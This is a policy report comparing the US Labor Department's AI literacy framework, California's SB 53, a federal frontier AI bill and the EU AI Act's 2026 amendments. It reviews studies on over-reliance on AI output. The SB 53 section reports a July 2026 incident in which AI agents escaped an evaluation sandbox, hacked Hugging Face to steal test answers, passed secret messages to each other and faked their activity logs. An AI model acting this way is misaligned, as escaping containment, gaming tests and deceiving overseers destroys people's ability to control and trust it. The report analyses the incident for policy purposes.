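Under the department's seven delivery principles, trainers should let people practise on real tasks, tie lessons to a particular job or industry, and teach human skills such as critical thinking alongside technical ones. They should also address missing prerequisites such as broadband or basic computer skills, offer routes to further learning, prepare the managers and counsellors who support workers, and keep the material easy to update. Some of the suggested exercises, such as comparing AI-generated work with one's own, could help people notice errors. The department didn't set a test that trained workers must pass.

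The fourth and fifth areas, evaluating outputs and using AI responsibly, contain nearly all the safety content. Workers should check an output's facts against trusted sources, look for missing steps and faulty logic, check that it answers the question and serves its purpose, and apply their own expertise. They should also keep confidential data out of the tool, know how to report misuse, and take more care when the stakes are higher. The U.S. Department of Labor states, "Workers remain responsible for the decisions and outputs they produce with AI tools."

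The department gives employers fewer and weaker suggestions. They can review where AI tools are being introduced, decide how much AI literacy each role needs, provide practice, and give staff clear guidance on appropriate use. The department doesn't suggest that they test a tool before buying it, record its errors, or give staff time to check its output.

AI companies appear as partners that have pledged free educational material, but vendors have no section of their own. By contrast, Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as first enacted, made AI literacy a duty of the organisations that provide or deploy AI.

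### A wrong summary

Suppose a maintenance supervisor at an apartment company asks an AI assistant to summarise a 40-page boiler inspection report. The inspector wrote that a pressure relief valve had failed its test, but the summary says all the valves passed.

A supervisor whose training was based on the framework should know that AI can sound confident when it is wrong. She should check the summary against a trusted source, here the inspection report, and take extra care because a faulty boiler can injure people. If she forwards the summary unchecked, she is responsible for the mistake under the framework. Her employer should have trained her and told her which uses are appropriate, but it could follow every suggestion in the framework without learning how often the tool misreads inspection reports. The vendor has nothing to do under the framework, although it is in the best position to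 fix the tool.

None of this decides who would pay. The framework is guidance, and an injured tenant could still sue the company under ordinary negligence law.

A little arithmetic shows why it matters who gets the job of preventing the error. If the tool produces n summaries a year, a share e of them contain a serious error, and the supervisor catches a share c of those errors, then

errors that get through = n × e × (1 − c)

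With 200 summaries a year and invented but not absurd values for the rest:

| | Wrong summaries a year | Share she catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Training | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| Better tool | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 70% | 1.2 |

Training and better tools multiply each other's benefits, so in principle nobody needs to choose between them. But the supervisor may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. If she caught only 20% of the better tool's errors, 3.2 would get through, slightly more than with training alone.

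### Does training work?

The most encouraging evidence comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how such models work and fail. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem but secretly left important information out of half of them. When trained pupils used one of these poor prompts anyway, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained pupils. The trained pupils also scored slightly higher on the problems, with 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

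Classes got the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The study also didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, which is the first thing the Labor Department asks of someone evaluating an output. Even so, the workshop changed what pupils did, not only what they said about themselves. Their questionnaire answers about AI didn't predict their behaviour or their scores.

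A much shorter lesson in Estonia did less well. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 high-school seniors eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of them wrong. Students who had first spent about four minutes reading a text on ChatGPT's workings and limits accepted 49% of the wrong answers. The control group accepted 56%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. The readers also rejected 37% of the correct answers, a statistically significant increase over the control group's 19%. They may have become warier of the tool without becoming better at telling when it was wrong. According to their research centre, TRR 318, Peters and Scharlau found something similar in image-classification experiments, where urging people to be sceptical of AI advice tended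 to make their performance worse.

Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which a short warning or a five-minute text did reduce over-reliance, though most of these used simulated AI systems rather than a chatbot.

More targeted training reduces some errors but not others. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 adults ranked items for survival scenarios and then discussed their rankings with GPT-4o. The model tended to repeat people's own mistakes, and the more it repeated, the worse the final rankings were. Everyone watched a video on AI literacy. One group then learned general prompting, while the other learned ways to stop the model from simply agreeing, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt. The odds that the model copied a wrong item in exactly the same position were about three quarters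 lower in the second group. But the model repeated just as many wrong items overall, and the final rankings didn't measurably improve.

Errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered doctors' diagnostic scores in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, even though the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group given error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment.

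Every doctor in this trial had the training, so we can't tell from it whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. It does show that considerable harm was still possible after 20 hours of instruction that included critically evaluating AI output, compared with 70 minutes for the Labor Department's own course.

Subject expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. The review reports that when later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where participants judged tutoring sessions, professional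 tutors were wrong 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 76% for members of the public.

### Accountability and the design of the tool

The framework relies on accountability as well as knowledge, since workers who expect to answer for a mistake should check more carefully. Experiments can roughly imitate that pressure by paying for accuracy. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 study in which people could consult a model chosen because it usually got the questions wrong. Participants with AI got 9% right, compared with 27% for those without it. Paying for accuracy raised the score with AI only to 16%. Workers facing dismissal might try harder, but they have little reason to look for errors they don't suspect.

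The way a tool presents its answers also affects whether people notice errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three aids for checking facts that an AI had extracted from documents: the full source text, the relevant passages, and an explanation written by a language model. The explanations let people check quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. In the boiler example, a vendor that added a fluent explanation to each summary could make the supervisor's job harder even if her training stayed the same.

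Even checking a model's sources, which is roughly what the Labor Department recommends, can backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model that cited sources. They resisted 92% of the model's wrong advice when they found no citation that supported it, but only 35% when they thought a citation supported it. The citation may not explain the whole difference, because physicians who already believed an answer may have been more likely to see support for it in the source.

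In the same study, the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 71% when working alone to 83% with the model. A person who sometimes trusts a bad answer can still do better with AI than without it if the tool is good enough. This makes the tool's quality more important, and users can't improve that quality by being careful.

Ben Green made a broader argument before chatbots were common, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required of them. He also found that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and blame front-line staff when things go wrong. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

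His first point holds up well, although training can change some habits. The second is harder to apply here, because he was writing about government decisions and the Labor Department is advising anyone who uses AI at work. But his remedy would be cheap to adopt. The department could plant errors in a set of summaries and test whether people who have finished its course catch more of them than people who haven't taken it.

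### The objection that this was never safety policy

A good reply to all this is that nobody offered these programmes as a substitute for safe systems. The order is about education, and the framework is a resource for people who design courses. Teaching people to use AI doesn't weaken the rules for developers, just as driving schools don't weaken the rules on brakes. The Labor Department's training office has no power over AI developers, so it would be odd for it to set testing standards for them. Workers are using these tools anyway, and it is better to teach them that a confident answer may be false than to leave them to find out on their own.

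This objection is largely right about the purpose of the programmes. In the same Action Plan, the administration described the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and called for research on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs), on controlling AI systems, and on evaluating them. It wouldn't have asked for that research if it thought careful users were enough.

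But the driving-school comparison only works if someone else is responsible for the brakes. Private companies face no broad federal AI law, so the worker's check on an ordinary AI office assistant may be the last, and sometimes the only, check. The literacy programmes didn't create that gap in the law, but their wording about responsibility makes it easier to blame the worker.

### Did anything move from systems to users?

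There is little sign that money or staff moved from model testing to AI literacy, as one would expect if safety had been reduced to literacy. The order and the guidance letter draw on existing education and job-training funds, which had not been paying for model testing. CSET lists nearly $84 million in apprenticeship grants from June 2025 and a request to merge eleven workforce programmes into one with a $2.9 billion budget, but these cover trades of every kind. Meanwhile, the administration asked for a larger CAISI budget. Different departments handle literacy and model testing, and there is no public evidence that staff moved from one to the other.

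Officials present AI literacy mainly as a cure for reluctance to use AI. In the Action Plan, the administration blames slow adoption partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology". Deputy Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling, in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* (2025), encouraged workers to embrace AI and described the plan as a strategy for global dominance. The Labor Department told Axios that it had designed its course for Americans "who may be a little fearful of or unsure about AI" (*Labor Department launches AI literacy course*, 2026). If officials seldom mention safety in this context, they are hardly redefining it as user competence.

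The strongest evidence of a shift is the Labor Department's earlier guidance. In October 2024, under Biden, the department published *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-Being*, a list of voluntary best practices for developers and employers. These included auditing AI systems that affect workers and keeping meaningful human oversight of employment decisions. In its 2026 framework, the department no longer addresses developers and mainly asks employers to train people.

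The second document doesn't simply narrow the first, because they deal with different problems. The first was about harms AI might cause workers, such as surveillance or biased hiring, while the second is about how workers use AI. Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, had called for the first document, so the change of government explains its loss at least as well as the leadership aim does.

Senator Todd Young's Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act, first introduced in 2024, comes closer to treating education as protection. The bill, which wouldn't relieve developers of any duty, would have the Commerce Department inform the public about AI's benefits and risks, including ways to recognise AI-generated media. The case for treating user competence as a safety measure is stronger here than in the office, because someone who gets a call in a faked version of their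 daughter's voice has no control over the software the caller used, and the caller won't follow a developer's rules.

### Answers for the literacy programmes

Executive Order 14277 required only government officials to act. The Labor Department expects workers to check AI outputs and encourages employers and training bodies to teach them how, but it leaves vendors out. The harms it covers are false or incomplete outputs, leaked data and misuse at work. The Action Plan adds job loss, a different kind of harm.

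The order set deadlines for agencies but created no rights enforceable in court. The framework binds no one.

There is decent evidence that officials acted on the guidance. The Arizona Department of Economic Security passed the guidance letter on to local boards in *Guidance for State and Local Workforce Development Systems on TEGL 03-25*. On 24 March 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor launched "Make America AI-Ready", a free text-message course that takes ten minutes a day for a week and follows the five content areas. Within two weeks the California Employment Development Department was advertising it in *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026). The Labor Department's launch announcement, *US Department of Labor launches 'Make America AI-Ready' initiative*, includes no plan to measure whether people who finish the course catch more errors.

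## Frontier AI bills in California and the US Congress

The Labor Department's AI literacy framework calls on workers to catch a model's mistakes but places no demands on the company that built it. By contrast, California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, puts duties on companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and none on users.

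Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on 29 September 2025 and presented it partly as good news for business. In the announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office wrote under the heading "California's AI dominance" that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in the state.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's text of the Act, opens with sixteen findings. The first, that California "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", is a boast and imposes no requirements. Later findings explain more of the law, showing that legislators wanted to balance AI's benefits against its risks and to spare smaller companies, but also found voluntary safety reporting too inconsistent to protect the public.

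The Act's only growth programme is CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing cluster that would give more people access to computing power. A consortium is supposed to design it and report by 1 January 2027, but that section, unlike the safety duties, takes effect only if the state funds it. Trump's leadership order of January 2025, by contrast, attached firm instructions to its growth aim.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

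- publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and any role that outside evaluators played
- send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
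- let employees who work on these risks report dangers without retaliation, and give them an anonymous internal channel

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Biased hiring software and leaked medical records don't count, however many people they affect.

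The legislature left the content of each framework largely to the company. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and outside assessment, but the law sets no minimum standard for these approaches. A company that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises to have outside experts test every model for biological risks therefore breaks the law if it skips the tests, while one that promises only to consider such testing can skip it legally.

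This gives companies a reason to promise little. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thinks xAI has done so. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes xAI's framework as barebones and cursory, although the company's founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could end humanity. Bullock believes that xAI complies with SB 53 anyway, and that California has no realistic way to make the company provide as much detail as its competitors do.

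### What California gave up

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI bill, after Newsom vetoed his SB 1047 in September 2024. The comparison below draws on CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of frontier AI rules, and on reporting by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors | Developers |
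| Outside audits | Required every year | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Damage threshold | $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Not a separate risk | A separate risk |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Included contractors | Employees who work on the relevant risks |

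SB 53 is weaker on almost every row. The exception is loss of control, which has since become the most pressing of these risks.

One reason Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. That reasoning supports a broader law, yet SB 53 also covers only very large models. Eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to block SB 1047, calling the dangers hypothetical. SB 53 fits their complaint better, because it dropped the duties that would have cost companies most.

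Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. CSIS found that sponsors added mandatory outside audits in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models used internally, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the top fine for one violation fell from 2% of revenue to 0.2%, and either amount would be negligible for the largest developers.

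*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025, *San Francisco Public Press*) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), makes a similar complaint about the whistleblower rules. But the industry was divided. A California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters and two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among the opponents.

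These cuts count as narrowing against an earlier draft under the definition used for the other cases. Californians lost no existing protection, because SB 1047 never took effect. The leadership wording in the final Act can't explain the cuts, because SB 1047 also contained CalCompute and Newsom still vetoed the bill.

### How the state has applied it

Cal OES has set up an online portal for incident reports and risk summaries. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the finding about California leading the world before describing the reporting duties. The repetition is harmless, but it shows that a purpose statement can spread from a law to an agency's web page without having any practical effect.

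The Act's first serious test came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access. AI agents running on the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Mission Local, citing an independent report, says about 700 agents joined the attack.

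At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an OES official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain, three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if all of these conditions hold:

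1. The model used deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.
3. It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met and the third would be the hardest to prove. They were unsure about the first, deception, because little was then known about whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later in August, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes the first condition much easier to meet than it seemed at the hearing. OES's reading may still be right because of the third condition.

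If so, the definition is badly designed. Officials want incident reports to work out whether a new kind of failure points to a larger danger, but under SB 53 someone has to establish the danger before the duty to report applies. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected or revealing events even when nobody has been hurt. OES says the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is reasonable, but this incident was not routine.

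The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more active than OES. In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3 Codex model. OpenAI said it was in compliance, and Bonta's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Bonta opened a formal investigation, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

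On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and failed to follow its internal policies. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

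The older laws may be more useful to Bonta. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while he wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from risky practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply that every major AI lab faces the same problem. OpenAI also says it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

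Bonta's complaint also describes California as a global technology hub, and he argues that AI can deliver economic growth and scientific breakthroughs only if companies develop it safely. The similar claim about California that opens SB 53 can therefore support an argument for safety as easily as one for leaving companies alone.

Nobody outside the state government can yet say how well companies comply with SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Reports to OES are exempt from public records requests, and its first anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, calls it a critical first step and says California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that enough information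 about serious incidents reaches the government.

In August 2026, a month after the attack, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same model as California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three and groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators removed compulsory audits and whistleblower protection. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which does require audits. Both laws copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face attack might not be reportable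 in those states either.

Illinois has no leading AI developers to protect, but that may not fully explain why it could require audits. New York isn't home to the largest developers either, and its audit requirement was dropped.

Illinois's audits may also be weak. Developers choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy to deal with. The state could limit this with detailed rules on auditors' independence, but SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to write them. Bullock doubts that any state government has the capacity to run such a programme for technology companies based elsewhere, and he doesn't blame the drafters.

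### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying the draft would help ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan as promising accountability "without smothering American innovation".

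The draft has 45 sections. Those on frontier models would turn much of SB 53 into federal law and add powers that no state has:

- **Section 102** would give CAISI $100 million a year, ten times what Congress gave it for 2026. CAISI would leave NIST and gain the power to write binding rules.
- **Section 111** would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports and to report incidents. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for the documents, which would deal with a framework as thin as xAI's.
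- **Section 112** would have CAISI license independent auditors, write rules on their conflicts of interest, and revoke the licences of bad ones.

Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A 30-day breach could therefore cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if California counted it as a single violation.

Other sections of the draft cover AI literacy in schools and a national pool of computing power for researchers, similar to CalCompute but larger. The draft would therefore put literacy and developer duties in one law, and neither would replace the other.

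The section on state law would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still enforce laws on how people use or deploy AI, as well as general laws that happen to apply to AI.

Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws. In 2025 he supported a moratorium that would have blocked most of them and, in Bullock's words, replaced them with "essentially nothing". He then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. Trahan, who had favoured stricter oversight, agreed after Anthropic's Mythos model showed what AI could do in cyberattacks. She accepted broad preemption (federal law overriding state law) in exchange for real duties for developers.

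### Is it a good bargain?

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone has proposed, and he would still vote it down as written.

Bullock's case in favour is mostly about capacity. He argues that AI may create severe national security problems within ten years, possibly within two, and that only the federal government has the money, expertise and authority to handle them. Because it can't build a competent regulator in a few months, he thinks it should start now, even if the first rules are modest. He points to June 2026, when the government used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model. Officials had to improvise because they had no law designed for the purpose.

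The argument depends on who runs the regulator. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, as his 2025 statement on CAISI suggests. Bullock concedes this but thinks legal powers would still be worth having in case a later secretary, or one who became alarmed, wanted to use them.

He also finds two gaps in the safety provisions. The draft protects whistleblowers only if they report a violation of federal law, so an engineer who warned the government about a dangerous but legal experiment could lose her job, whereas SB 53 protects safety staff in that position. CAISI could penalise a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, but it is unclear whether anyone could make the developer act on the auditor's findings. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix both gaps.

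Bullock's main objection is to preemption, specifically how much state law it would override. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal standards. It also expected preemption to override California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking. If preemption went little further than the frontier laws, Bullock would consider it very reasonable to exchange state rules for federal ones.

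He thinks courts would go further because they often give more weight to what a law does than to how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling certain pig meat worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from regulating. Similarly, a state law that forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm is worded as a rule about deployment. If companies could obey it only by retraining the model, a court might treat it as a rule about development and strike it down.

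The larger loss would be laws that states haven't written yet. The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rule less than ten months after Newsom signed the Act. Under the draft, California could not close that gap until the three years were up. Until then, it would have to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department to act. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said the bill would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling.

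California's approach to federal law is more careful. SB 53 does not apply where Congress has preempted it, but it lets OES accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Adding a similar test to the draft would address much of Bullock's objection.

### What preemption costs now

The White House has pursued preemption mainly as a way to win the AI race. In its July 2025 Action Plan, it proposed restricting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 is still in force. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework and asked for a light national law that would override existing and future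 state ones.

By September, senators were discussing much heavier duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in court. The draft would also override state laws. The negotiators hadn't published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

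Two days after Stan's article, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The first two requests were close to what the senators were already discussing. The third would remove the part of the bargain that Republicans such as Obernolte have wanted most.

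Supporters of preemption have had to offer more over time. In 2025 they proposed a ten-year moratorium and offered almost nothing in return, and Congress dropped the moratorium. In June 2026 Obernolte offered transparency rules and audits in exchange for three years of preemption, and by September the talks included a power to block models. Mythos and the summer's incidents probably did more to increase these offers than any change in views about leadership. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

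### Whether leadership terms weakened the duties

In California, the leadership wording seems to have had very little effect. Concern about the state's AI industry shaped the legislation through a veto, lobbying and late amendments, and it would probably have had the same effect if the findings had never mentioned leadership. Newsom arguably signed the later bill because its duties were lighter. CalCompute doesn't explain his signature, since it was also in the bill he vetoed.

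The federal draft differs in that its most important competitiveness term, preemption, is an operative provision. The federal duties are stronger than California's in most respects. Preemption didn't weaken them, and it may be the only reason a Republican sponsor accepted them. But it would displace state law, including laws on subjects that the draft's safety sections don't cover. Whether that is a net loss depends on how courts would interpret one phrase and how seriously the Commerce Department would take its new job. Bullock's verdict seems right on the current wording, though a narrower clause would change it.

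### Answers for California and Congress

| Question | SB 53 | Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones. OES receives reports and the attorney general enforces. | Large frontier developers, licensed auditors, CAISI and the Commerce Department |
| Which harms count? | Mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, or loss of control | Similar catastrophic risks |
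| Does the duty bind? | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, but companies write their own frameworks. | It would, with fines of up to $1 million a day and federal minimum standards. |
| What shows that someone carried it out? | Published frameworks of uneven quality, a reporting portal, and a lawsuit against OpenAI brought under older laws | Nothing. Neither this draft nor the Senate's has become law, so the federal bills have no record of implementation. |

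## The EU AI Act and its 2026 simplification

The European Union already had duties on AI developers while Congress was debating whether to impose them. It enacted its AI Act in 2024 and postponed or relaxed parts of it in 2026, largely in the name of competitiveness.

Article 1 puts economic and protective aims in one sentence. As reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market, encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, provide strong safeguards for people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation.

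The market aim is also the Act's legal foundation. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a research briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Act rests on Article 114 of an EU treaty, which allows measures to improve the single market. Without a shared EU law, a company selling hiring software might have to meet 27 national sets of safety rules. One set of rules removes that obstacle, so safety duties can serve the market aim. The EU later used the same article to loosen those duties.

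### From product safety to duties on companies

The EU regulates AI in roughly the way it regulates lifts or toys. A company that puts an AI system on the market, called a provider, must first show that the system meets certain requirements. This also applies to foreign companies, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An organisation that uses the system is called a deployer and has its own duties.

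Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as biometrics, hiring, education and access to essential services. Annex I lists product safety laws, such as those on medical devices and toys, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by these laws can be high-risk. The Act also bans some practices and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

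A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks, check the training data for bias, test accuracy and resistance to attack, and document all this. After the sale, it must monitor the software and report serious incidents. An employer that uses the software must follow the instructions and have trained people oversee it. Public bodies and some other deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. These safeguards don't depend on applicants knowing about AI.

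The requirements are general, so European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into technical specifications called harmonised standards. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows these standards. Without them, the company must work out for itself how accurate its system must be.

### The Commission's argument

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Niestadt traces the reasoning behind the proposal to a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who warned that too much regulation could make EU companies less competitive.

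The European Commission stated this aim openly. Its slides for member states, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), call simplification "a support tool to EU competitiveness". In the proposal itself, included in Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), an Estonian government file, the Commission promised to help Europe "strengthen its position as the AI continent". The Commission also promised not to lower the protection of health, safety or fundamental rights.

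According to Niestadt, the Commission estimates the savings at up to €429.5 million a year. Just over half of that, €222.75 million, would come from changing the rule on AI literacy. Delaying the high-risk duties would save between €68 million and €204 million.

The Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) disputes this and calls the savings estimates one-sided. The criticism seems fair. A duty to look for bias costs a software company money but also spares some applicants an unjust rejection, and an estimate of administrative savings leaves out that benefit.

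### What each institution wanted

The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both had to agree. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, follows most of the provisions through the negotiation.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, early 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Start once standards are ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Fixed dates | Fixed dates | 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
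| AI literacy | Governments promote it and companies have no general duty | A February draft had governments encourage companies | Companies must support it | Companies must support it, with no set level |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No new ban | Ban on both | Ban on sexual images made without consent | Ban on both from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office | Supervises more AI systems | Also covers companies in the same group | More staff, and an instruction to promote competitiveness | Wider supervision and detailed powers, without that instruction |

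Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45. The resulting regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

### The delay

The Annex III duties moved back by 16 months and the Annex I duties by 12. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a paper by a technology trade association that supported the delay, attributes the delay to missing standards and guidance. A small maker of medical software can hardly be expected to comply before the standards are finished. Some member states also hadn't set up the authorities meant to supervise companies.

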